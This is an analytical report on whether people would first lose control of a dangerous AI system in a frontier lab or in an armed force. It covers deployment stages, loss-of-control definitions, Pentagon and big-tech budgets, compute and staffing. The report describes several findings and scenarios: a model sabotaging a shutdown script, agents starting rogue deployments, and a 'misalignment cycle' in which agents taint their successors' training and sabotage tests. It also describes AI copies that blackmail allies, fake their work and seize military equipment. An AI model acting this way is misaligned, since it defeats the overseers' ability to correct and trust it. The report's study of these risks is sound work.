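# Civilian AI labs or armed forces: where dangerous AI capability first exists

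## The question and its terms

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies known as frontier labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train these models and use them first, and armed forces receive them later. In August 2026, for example, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic's staff were heavily using an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared stronger than anything the company sold and that it had no plans to release. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that on 31 August US defence personnel gained approved versions of ChatGPT and Grok, chatbots the public had used for years, on the Pentagon's portal GenAI.mil.

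Some people infer from this order of events that if humans ever lose control of a dangerous AI system, it will happen in a civilian lab, before any army has built the system into its operations. Military deployment would then be a secondary source of that risk, though it may do other harm. Whether they are right depends partly on facts about companies and armies, and partly on what "dangerous", "control" and "deployment" mean.

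### From training to military use

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that drew on advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes how a developer makes a model. In pre-training, the developer passes an enormous body of text, images and other data through a neural network for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the model learns general patterns. In post-training, the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises the others. At this stage only the staff who are training the model can use it.

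Testing overlaps with training, since developers alternate between the two until the model meets their specification. Company staff, and sometimes outside specialists, examine what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers can miss a dangerous ability.

The company may next use the model in its own business. This is internal deployment, and it counts as deployment even if the model is never sold. Employees use the model to write software or generate training data for other models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment and monitoring afterward. Some models, apparently including Model 2, are only deployed internally.

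Release means giving people outside the developer access to a model. Most frontier labs keep the weights private and sell access through a website or a programming interface, so they can still monitor for abuse, change the model or withdraw it. Other developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight. Anyone can run and alter an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it.

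Defence staff still have to wait for accreditation, the official security approval that software needs before it may run on a government network. The US Defense Department grades its networks by Impact Level (IL), with IL5 covering sensitive unclassified data and IL6 and IL7 covering classified data. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT was approved for unclassified work at IL5 only after months of security testing. The potential users at this point are the more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors whom GenAI.mil serves. The access lag is the time from a model's public release to its arrival on a defence network, and it would be negative if defence users got the model first. An Impact Level concerns the protection of data, not whether the model behaves as its developers meant it to.

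Military integration begins when a model connects to military data, tools and decisions, for instance when it sifts intelligence reports for a targeting staff or sends instructions to other military software. A chatbot on an approved network falls well short of this. The Pentagon's ChatGPT helps with unclassified documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration; a person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of filling out travel forms. The integration lag is the further time needed to get from that kind of access to integration. Once a model is integrated, its users are analysts, planners and commanders with the right clearance, and the company that trained it may see little of what it does on a classified network.

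The technology does not determine this order. A government could ask for a model before its public release, or an army could train its own.

### Capability, misalignment and control

A dangerous capability is an ability that would let an AI system cause severe harm or evade human control if it, or its user, tried. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase without defining it in their glossary. Their nearest equivalent to a definition is a list of seven abilities relevant to loss of control: acting autonomously on long plans, deceiving people, inferring what people believe and want, knowing facts about its own situation (such as whether it is under test), evading oversight, persuading, and making or maintaining copies of itself. Under the definition used here, a model that could break into a power company's computers has a dangerous capability from the time training produces it, even if the model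 refuses every request to do so and nobody has yet found a use for the ability. Such a capability may therefore first exist in one place and first do damage in another.

A model's abilities depend on both its training and the software that developers and customers add around it. This software lets the model plan, use tools and act on the world, and it can draw out abilities that the bare model did not show.

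Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes a misaligned system as one that pursues unintended objectives. Bengio and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It still navigated competently, but toward a goal the researchers had not intended.

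The *International AI Safety Report* allows "unintended" to mean unintended by developers, users, particular communities or society at large, depending on context. The choice matters for armed forces because a developer and its military user may want different things. Vincent reports that Anthropic insisted on contract terms that would keep the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose. If a model obeyed an officer's order to help with either, it would be acting against its developer's wishes but in line with its user's. It is clearer to call that a dispute over use, and to keep "misaligned" for a system that pursues ends its developers did not intend.

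This report follows Bengio and colleagues in defining loss of control as a situation in which an AI system operates outside "anyone's" control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define it as a situation in which "the human operator" can no longer prevent, constrain or revert outcomes that nobody wanted. The two definitions usually cover the same events, but they can differ if, for example, a lab's engineers can no longer stop a model while the owner of the data centre can still cut the power. The operator has then arguably lost control, but it would be odd to say that everyone has.

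Both groups of writers also allow for a slower, *passive* loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that their oversight becomes a formality, without any system resisting them. Armies are as exposed to this as companies are. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote a 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, that names both militaries and companies as places where dependence on automation could go too far. The argument about civilian labs mostly concerns the *active* form, in which a system undermines human control by its own actions.

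Bengio and colleagues argue that active loss of control requires three conditions at once: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity to do so. The first two come largely from training. People choose the environment, which the report breaks down into how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An army's command network would clearly be critical, but Bengio and colleagues also count AI development as a critical sector, alongside infrastructure and government decision-making. A model working on a frontier lab's own computers may write the code that trains its successors, close to the weights and chips it would need to copy itself. Much of the disagreement over labs and armies is about which of them first brings all three conditions together.

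Experts disagree about whether loss of control will happen at all. Some of the experts cited by Bengio and colleagues think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. One can ask where loss of control would happen first without settling whether it will happen.

It might also come gradually. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a warning scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, worrying behaviour appears only in research settings or controlled evaluations. Level 2 covers sporadic incidents in products people are using, and by level 5 control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and correction no longer works. The scale therefore treats warning signs inside a laboratory as the mildest. This is reasonable for a sealed experiment but much less reassuring for an unreleased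 model that does a company's daily engineering, and the scale's wording doesn't make clear where such a model belongs.

### What loss of control is not

Much of what people fear from military AI falls under other headings, such as misuse, in which a person intends the harm and stays in control of the tool. Bengio and colleagues cite company analyses indicating that state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations. In these operations, the AI does what the hackers ask.

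An accident can happen without anyone intending harm. AI coding assistants, for example, often write insecure code. One study that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite examined more than 7,700 AI-generated files and found security flaws in about 12 percent of the code. If a firm ships a flawed file and suffers a break-in as a result, that is an accident, and the firm can patch the file.

Weapon malfunction is the military version, and it long predates today's AI. In February 1991, a software timing error kept an American Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had no goals of its own, its crew could have switched it off at any moment, and engineers corrected the software.

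Bengio and colleagues also classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. This is fair as far as causes go, since in both cases a system fails to work as intended, but after a loss of control people can no longer stop the system and repair it. In February 2026 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues still treated loss of control as hypothetical, so the best illustrations are partial ones from experiments. Palisade Research, which tests AI models for such behaviour, gave models tasks in a sealed environment along with a script that would shut the environment down midway. In the first trials OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority made sabotage rarer, but some models still did it, which suggests that unclear instructions explain only part of the result. The experimenters observed some capability and some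 propensity, but they kept control throughout, in an environment that offered the models no way out.

### Why the question is new

Nobody had to ask whether nuclear weapons would first exist in civilian or military hands. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs in 1945, and the Soviet, British, French and Chinese bombs also came from state programmes. Any failure or misuse would therefore happen in government hands. General-purpose AI was developed in companies, and governments are their customers. Bengio and colleagues list twelve language systems as examples, none of them built by a defence ministry. Eleven come from firms in the United States, China, Canada, France and South Korea, and the twelfth, Apertus, comes from Swiss public research institutions.

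The question is whether, if people lose control of a dangerous AI system, this will happen inside the company that built it, before any armed force has integrated that system or one like it.

The answer affects where safeguards should go. If dangerous capability first exists inside a company, safeguards have to be in place before the company uses a new model internally: outside testing, strict limits on what the model can access, close monitoring, and secure storage of the weights. Checks at release would come too late, and rules on autonomous weapons, which may be worth having for other reasons, would come later still. If an army could have it first, by training its own system or by giving a purchased one powers that no lab would give it, rules for companies would not cover the danger, and someone would have to inspect classified networks that outsiders seldom see.

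Anthropic's report addresses part of this question, arguing that catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic considers most manageable is less likely in external use than in internal use. That is a company's judgement of its own models, and a defence ministry with its own networks and weapons is not a typical external user.

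## The argument that control would be lost in a civilian lab first

The argument has five premises:

1. Companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems.
2. They put those systems to real use before anyone else has them.
3. That use is enough for people to lose control of a system.
4. Armed forces get the systems later, and integrate them later still.
5. No separate military system becomes dangerous sooner.

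If all five hold, people first lose control of a dangerous system in a civilian lab, before any army has integrated it.

Parts of this argument are already in print. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) recall that their organisation, the safety group Apollo Research, predicted a year earlier that companies would deploy their most capable systems internally first, and that these internal systems would carry the highest risk of loss of control. They add that the first series of real incidents came in 2026, and that all of them were serious but containable and began in internal deployment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that labs should at least test for dangerous capabilities before staff start using a model widely.

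METR has since studied the strongest models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally (*Progress Report*, 2026). It judged it plausible that agents there had a motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate on their own without any human knowing, and could have done so. This partly supports premise 3, but starting a small rogue deployment is much easier than keeping one going after the company notices.

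Pistillo and colleagues describe how a misaligned agent doing ordinary work on AI development could exploit its position as an insider. It could influence the training of the next model so that its successor is misaligned too, and sabotage the tests that would reveal this. Each generation would then be more capable than the last but no better aligned, a process they call a "misalignment cycle". Few people would be watching, since even at Anthropic, where automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, staff read only about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues think the risk could arise before AI research is fully automated.

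All of this concerns companies. The comparison with armies is the subject of premises 4 and 5, and these writers mostly leave it to their readers.

### Why the conclusion needs all five

The conclusion follows only if all the premises hold. If a government laboratory trained the strongest models, or if companies handed each new model to an army as soon as training ended, the army could lose control first. If internal use gave a model too little opportunity to escape control, it would leave the company without incident and people would lose control of it somewhere else. If armies integrated new models as fast as labs put them to work, the two would be about equally likely to lose control first. And a narrow system that an army built, say to break into enemy networks, could cause the first loss of control even if every general-purpose model came from a company and reached the army late.

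The word "enough" in premise 3 raises a further difficulty. If it means only that internal use *could* end in a loss of control, the premises establish only that labs are exposed to the risk first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous model has a 1 percent chance each month of getting out of a lab's control, and that an army integrates the model after a year. The chance that the lab has lost control by then is about 11 percent. In the other 89 percent of cases, the lab and the army are both running the model, and the five premises don't settle which loses control first. The stronger conclusion, that control would be lost in a lab first, requires the loss to come quickly compared with the time the army takes to integrate the model.

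That time is the total gap:

**total gap = time in internal deployment + access lag + integration lag**

The total gap is the time from when the company first uses the model for real work until an armed force has integrated it. If a company uses a model for four months before release, a defence network offers it eight months after release, and integration takes another six months, the gap is eighteen months. If defence users instead get the model two months before release, the gap falls to eight months.

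The release date cancels out of this sum. If a company postpones release by three months, internal deployment lasts three months longer and the access lag is three months shorter, so the total gap stays the same unless the army's own date moves. This is useful because release dates have become hard to pin down. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from AI Futures, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, notes that Anthropic began using the first version of its model Claude Mythos internally on 24 February and had not released it to the public four months later, although some outside partners had it. Even a model that a company never releases has a total gap, provided that some army eventually gets it.

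Releasing the model, however, makes it less certain that control would be lost in a lab first. While the model stays inside the lab, control can be lost only there. Once customers have it, a bank or a software firm could lose control of it while the army is still waiting for accreditation. It is therefore safer to claim that control would be lost in civilian hands first than in a lab first.

Writers on military technology disagree about how long armed forces are likely to take to adopt AI. Paul Scharre, in *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributes slow adoption to bureaucracy, delays in purchasing and military cultures that resist change. Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, argues in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026) that armies move much faster than civilian institutions because even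 small advantages matter in war, other people suffer many of the consequences of failure, and secrecy hides the failures. He quotes a Pentagon strategy under which staff are to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". He also notes that US forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in opening their operations in Iran less than 24 hours after the Pentagon had labelled the company a national security risk.

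Sullivan's evidence suggests that armies are less far behind labs, but not that they would have a new capability first. He compares armies with hospitals and ordinary businesses, whereas the argument compares them with frontier labs, which can use a new model without buying it from anyone. An army can adopt AI faster than most civilian organizations and still start using a model later than the company that built it.

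### Where the capability exists, where control fails, where the harm falls

The location of an AI catastrophe can mean where the dangerous capability first exists, where people first lose control, or where the harm is done. *Beware delaying public deployment* separates these in a simplified account of an AI takeover, in which a company uses a misaligned model internally to build a stronger successor, and the direct catastrophe comes only after the company releases that successor to the public. In the AI 2027 scenario, for instance, the decisive failure comes in 2027 and the killing in 2030. AI Futures concludes that safeguards applied at release would probably come too late.

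Four cases show how far the places can drift apart.

| Case | Dangerous capability first exists | People first lose control | Harm is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system escapes during company testing | In the lab | In the lab | Wherever the system can reach |
| Training makes a system misaligned, but it behaves well until an army connects it | In the lab | In the army (arguably in the lab) | Wherever the army's systems reach |
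| An army wires a weak system to weapons | In the army, once system and weapon are joined | In the army, if at all | On or near the battlefield, perhaps beyond |
| A foreign army steals a model | In the lab | In the foreign army, if at all | Wherever that army uses it |

An escape during testing fits the conclusion best. It doesn't depend on premise 2, because testing can happen before the company puts the model to any real use, and so before the total gap begins. Such an escape can still harm outsiders. Pistillo and colleagues report that misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and other companies.

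It is much harder to say where control is first lost when a model behaves well until an army connects it. Its misalignment came from training, in the lab. But while it worked there, engineers could have switched it off or retrained it at any time, and it is odd to say that people have lost control of something they can still switch off. On that reading, the first loss happens in the army, and premise 3 is false of this system because internal use was not enough for control to be lost. One might answer that the engineers' control was of little use if they had no reason to suspect anything. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) calls loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because it may be difficult to say, particularly in advance, at what point people lose it.

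The case is plausible. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned, and Scharre describes scheming by AI as a new kind of insider threat for militaries. A capable system might also have a reason to wait. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky imagines hostile AI systems that mostly behave until they see a real chance of winning, much as people planning a revolution avoid isolated attacks that would fail. A system that reasoned this way would be unlikely to reveal itself in a lab where engineers could retrain it. This is a problem for the labs-first argument, because a system that is better at deception may first fail visibly at a later stage and further from the lab.

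If the model has meanwhile helped to train its successors, the answer is again the civilian lab. The company would have lost control of its own development process, even though each model in the series still did as it was told, and the army would receive a system with a fault that the lab had already failed to stop.

The US Army's Patriot system is a precedent for a weak system connected to weapons. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot, which had failed at Dhahran twelve years earlier, shot down two friendly aircraft. Scharre writes that humans were in the loop both times, but that automation contributed to their not understanding how the system worked. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the general problem, automation bias, as a tendency to over-rely on a machine even when evidence contradicts it, which can lead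 to accidents and unintended escalation. The shootings were accidents, and people could still stop the system. After the second one, the military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion.

Cyberweapons are harder to call back. The Russian worm NotPetya spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets in 2017 and did $10 billion of damage, though it had none of the abilities that worry people about frontier models. If a weak AI system did something similar, or set off a war that nobody could stop, Stix and colleagues would probably count it as a loss of control, which would refute premise 5. They accept plain malfunction, as well as misalignment, as a trigger, and one of their examples is an AI system that escalates a conflict into mutual bombing. Anyone who reserves the term for systems that actively resist their operators would call it a different kind of disaster. The premise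 is easier to defend on that narrower definition, but only because the definition excludes some of the worst things a weak military system could do.

Theft is different because when a foreign army steals a model, the thieves control the stolen copy, so the system is not yet operating outside anyone's control. But theft shortens the total gap, since a thief doesn't wait for a release or a contract and may have little interest in accreditation. If the theft happens on the day the company first uses the model, the access lag becomes negative and cancels the time in internal deployment, leaving only the integration lag. Premise 4 may then fail for that army, and if the army later loses control, the first loss of control will be military. The lab would still be the best place to prevent it. METR recommends stronger security for model weights, and AI Futures lists theft among the reasons why withholding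 a model from the public may not contain it.

### Capability and connections

The most serious objection to the argument is that danger depends on what a system is connected to as well as how capable it is. A mediocre model with authority to launch missiles could kill thousands of people, which is far more harm than a brilliant model could do on a sealed computer.

Stix and colleagues build a framework on this idea. Experts disagree about which capabilities would permit loss of control and how much of each it would take, so Stix and colleagues suggest managing three things that people can already decide: the system's deployment context, the resources within its reach (its "affordances") and its permissions. Bengio and colleagues describe a deployment environment in much the same terms. Military use alone does not make a context high-stakes in Stix and colleagues' view, since a system that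 only scans and transliterates archive documents for the military would not qualify, while one in active use for targeting would.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the point more sharply, arguing that alignment failures turn "from inconveniences to existential threats" once they occur in military contexts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. In an essay that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they distinguish capability from power and expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations. Sullivan notes that they treat military AI as an exception that needs deeper analysis, so their optimism does not obviously extend to armies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the standard survey of the field, said that the likelihood of active loss of control depends mainly on whether AI systems have the necessary abilities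 and whether they would use them. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, adds the deployment environment as a separate condition.

The objection applies to civilian labs as well as to the army. Stix and colleagues, like Bengio and colleagues, count AI development among the high-stakes contexts, and an agent that writes a frontier lab's training code is already connected to powerful systems, though not to weapons.

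Defenders of the labs-first view also reply that an able system can acquire connections nobody gave it. Karnofsky, who offers the fullest version of this reply, assumes a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can do from a computer. He estimates that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year. Those copies could earn money by trading, recruit or blackmail human allies, and have the allies rent servers that the authorities would not think to shut down. They could also exploit security holes in their own company's computers and fake evidence that they were working hard. Karnofsky thinks people may well have put AI in charge of drones and aircraft by then, but he does not think the danger depends on it, because the copies could take over military equipment or have it built.

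Some of this also appears in more cautious sources. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues include unauthorised connections to outside systems in their description of losing control of AI. One of their seven warning indicators is a system obtaining resources beyond its authorised limits, for example by gaining higher permissions or enlisting human help. Stix and colleagues concede that future systems might persuade people to grant them more affordances and permissions, or get around their restrictions in ways nobody foresees.

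The reply is convincing for very capable systems but much weaker for less capable ones. Karnofsky assumes human-level ability and a vast population of cooperating copies, and a system well short of that may never get past the company's firewall. He also writes that AI systems already operating drones might find it fairly straightforward to defend a piece of territory, which suggests that military connections would help. AI Futures similarly argues that a system would need more capability to take over from inside a company than after public deployment.

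So the lab has the stronger system, while the army's system may need less strength to do the same damage. The size of the lab's lead depends on how many months behind the army is in total and how fast AI is improving. The lab reaches the danger point first if its lead is larger than the advantage that weapons and command networks would give the army's system; otherwise the army does. The gap can be measured in months, but that advantage is very hard to estimate, and people who disagree about whether labs or armies would reach the danger point first are often making different guesses about it.

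### The first loss and the worst loss

Even if all five premises are true and people first lose control in a civilian lab, it wouldn't follow that military deployment is a secondary source of risk. That conclusion also requires a sixth premise, that the first loss of control matters more than the worst one.

Stix and colleagues separate *bounded* loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, from *strict* loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Of the twelve concrete scenarios they plotted from the literature, eight were bounded and four strict. If the first loss is strict, there will be no later loss to compare it with, so the sixth premise is true. After a bounded loss, people recover from the damage, and the worst loss may still happen later and somewhere else.

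*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of conflicts outside those between great powers, splits the risk into the probability that someone deploys a misaligned system and the expected harm if they do. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has a 10 percent chance of losing control and would do one unit of harm if it did, while an army has a 2 percent chance and would do ten units. The lab is five times as likely to lose control and will probably do so first, but its expected harm is 0.1 units, compared with 0.2 for the army. "First", "most likely" and "most harmful" are therefore separate claims, and calling a risk "secondary" could mean that it is not the first, not the most likely or not the most harmful.

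Conflict may raise both parts of the sum, because it encourages hasty deployment with fewer safeguards in places where institutions are least able to notice misalignment. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* presents this as the most speculative of its three hypotheses, with little direct evidence. The worst loss of control would also not necessarily be military. Stix and colleagues classify their mutual-bombing example as bounded, since even a devastating war would usually stay within some region, while a system that escaped from a lab and copied itself widely might not.

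The first loss of control still deserves extra weight, for two reasons. First, it may be irreversible. Despite its warnings about armies, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also says that people will get only one chance to align human-level AI correctly. If that is right, an army could not make the outcome any worse after a lab's attempt had failed. Second, the first loss may cause the later ones, as it would in a misalignment cycle, where the army's faulty model is derived from the lab's.

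A smaller first failure could instead serve as a warning. The Patriot's operators stopped relying on it after two shootings, and armies might likewise be more careful with a model's successors if a lab had briefly lost control of it. Karnofsky doubts that warnings would be enough. He observes that civil wars usually have warning signs too, and people still go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of success.

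## Money, computing power and staff in companies and defence ministries

The Pentagon accepts that companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. When its Chief Digital and AI Office awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, it described frontier companies as leading the development of the most advanced models and called its own approach "commercial-first" (CDAO, 2025). This doesn't rule out a secret government rival to those models, which a government would be unlikely to announce. But a rival would need money, chips and skilled people on a large scale, and outsiders can estimate much of this.

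The figures here are mostly American because US companies own most of the world's AI computing power. The United States also publishes its defence budget in unusual detail, while China's spending is harder to see.

### What the money buys

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are paying for most of the new data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds their forecasts of capital spending for 2026 to a total of $720–740 billion. For the Pentagon, Breaking Defense (2025) itemised the request for autonomy in fiscal 2026, the budget year that began in October 2025. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) covers much of the following year's request for drones and AI. (The Defense Department has used the name Department of War since 2025.)

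Labs rarely publish the cost of a single training run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, counting energy and the use of the chips.

| Item | Amount | What it pays for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, capital spending 2026 | About $220 billion | Data centres and chips, also warehouses | Fitzgerald |
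| Alphabet, capital spending 2026 | $195–205 billion | Data centres and chips for Google's products, cloud customers and Google DeepMind | Fitzgerald |
| Microsoft, capital spending 2026 | About $170 billion | Data centres and chips for its own products and cloud customers | Fitzgerald |
| Meta, capital spending 2026 | $135–145 billion | Data centres and chips for its apps and its AI lab | Fitzgerald |
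| One frontier training run | Over $1 billion by 2027 (projection) | The final run only, without the experiments before it | Cottier and colleagues |
| Pentagon autonomy, fiscal 2026 request | $13.4 billion | Mostly aerial drones | Breaking Defense |
| Pentagon "Drone Dominance", fiscal 2027 request | $53.6 billion | Drones, defences against drones, logistics, some software | Department of War |
| Pentagon AI infrastructure, fiscal 2027 request | $46 billion | Data centres and chips | Department of War |
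| Other Pentagon AI in the same request | $2.9 billion | Classified projects ($2.4 billion) and faster adoption of AI | Department of War |
| July 2025 awards to four frontier labs | Up to $200 million each | AI agents for military tasks | CDAO |

Capital spending overstates what the companies put into frontier models, since much of the equipment serves ordinary cloud customers. OpenAI's computing budget is a narrower measure. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That is almost four times the Pentagon's whole 2026 request for autonomy. Adding the $50 billion to the big companies' totals would be double counting, because OpenAI rents most of its machines from firms like these.

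The Pentagon's four July 2025 contracts have a combined ceiling of $800 million, which equals about eight hours of the four big companies' capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. The contracts pay for applying existing models to military tasks, and the labs would have trained those models anyway.

Very little in the Pentagon's 2026 budget request resembles a frontier AI lab's spending. Of the $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems (Sherman, 2025, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*), $9.4 billion was for aerial drones, about $2.6 billion for vehicles on land, on the water and underwater, and $1.2 billion for software and other supporting technology. CDO Magazine (2025) lists another $200 million for AI and automation technologies, which is the maximum value of a single lab's contract. Some of the $13.4 billion may not involve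 AI, because people steer the remotely operated systems.

The Pentagon's stated total for autonomy quadruples in fiscal 2027, from $13.4 billion to $53.6 billion, but the two totals cover different things. The 2027 total includes $14.4 billion for defences against drones, which the Pentagon had counted separately the year before, and $13.5 billion for logistics. Software that lets autonomous machines work together gets $4.5 billion. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), the Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, said that all the drone and counter-drone money was going into existing systems and technologies.

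The Department of War wants to use the $46 billion for AI infrastructure to replace scattered clusters of chips with a large government-owned system, including regional centres that would support a "strategic training core". It has not said publicly what it would train there. It might train a frontier model, or it might adjust purchased models to classified data, which takes far less computing power. But the sum is close to OpenAI's computing budget for 2026, and it would probably buy more computing power, because the government would own many of the machines for years while OpenAI pays rent. If the department put most of that money into one training effort, it could plausibly compete with the labs.

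The request suggests that the money would be split among several efforts. It also covers facilities that contractors would own and run, computing centres beside regional military commands, and container-sized data centres for use in the field. Two other published figures may be parts of the $46 billion, so adding them to it could count the same money twice. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan for AI supercomputers in highly secure data centres, and Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a $4.2 billion budget line that had received nothing in the two previous years.

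Congress has not provided the money. The administration put the whole $46 billion into a $350 billion package that it hoped to pass by reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority. Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill*, reports that by 12 November the House had backed a framework with only $60 billion for defence, and that the Senate had not voted on one before the midterm elections. A week later, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said that the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026).

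Senators have tried to save part of the package. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* would move nearly $69 billion of it into the ordinary budget. The bill would give the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group an additional $3 billion, while the administration had requested up to $54.6 billion for the group. In total, the bill would provide about $489 billion for buying weapons and for research and development. The four companies' capital spending in 2026 is about 50% higher than that total.

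Military commands also struggle to fund everyday AI software. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explains that they mostly pay for it from the same accounts as training and maintenance, which the war with Iran has drained. Lackey's firm sells such software, so he has an interest in the complaint, but the competition for money is real.

The companies' lead depends on investors. In the year to autumn 2026, Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). If investors lost patience, construction of new data centres could slow sharply, although the companies would keep the ones they already have.

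### Who has the computers

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The five companies mostly rent out their computing power, while OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use.

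Epoch AI's median estimates for the frontier labs at that date are 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's supply of computing power, and that the leading labs together probably used less than half. Others therefore use a good deal of it, and someone with enough money or authority might redirect that share.

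Governments own little of the computing power used for AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' share of the computing power in known AI supercomputers rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The leading machine in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips. The strongest government machine, El Capitan, had 22 percent of Colossus's performance. El Capitan belongs to the US Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which works mainly on nuclear weapons, and is used much of the time to simulate them. By the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using more than eight times the computing power of Colossus.

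The Energy Department is planning larger machines. In October 2025 Nvidia announced one with 100,000 of its newer Blackwell chips for Argonne, a civilian science laboratory. It would still have far less computing power than the leading AI labs.

Private firms are also central to the military's plans. In November 2026 the Army offered land at nine bases to developers of data centres and power plants, with the Army as landlord (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). Amazon said in November 2025 that it would invest up to $50 billion in computing for US government customers, including those with secret and top-secret work, and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. That is more than half the power OpenAI's whole fleet drew in December 2025. If Amazon builds it all, classified computing could reach the scale of a frontier lab without the Pentagon owning any of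 the chips.

### Pay, hiring and clearances

Chips are of little use without people who know how to train models on them, and the US government is at a large disadvantage in hiring those people. The standard federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. Researchers at frontier labs often earn several times that, much of it in shares, and in 2025 the press reported that Meta had offered a few of them more than $100 million over several years. Those offers were exceptional, but they show how scarce companies think the most experienced researchers are.

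In the January 2026 memo that set the Pentagon's AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) ordered the use of special hiring and pay powers throughout the department and gave each part of it 60 days to submit a plan for recruiting AI staff. These powers can raise salaries, though hardly to the labs' level. The recruits would support seven leading projects, none of which is to train a frontier model. The projects include a competition to find new ways of fighting with and against AI, agents for battle management, faster simulations and the GenAI.mil portal. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's summary, also describes plans to bring in engineers from a federal programme called Tech Force to help rebuild the department's data platform, partly so that it can finally pass an audit.

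Security clearances further reduce the number of researchers available for classified work. Access generally requires US citizenship, which many researchers at American labs lack, and a background investigation that can take months. A company, by contrast, can put a new employee to work on its best model within days.

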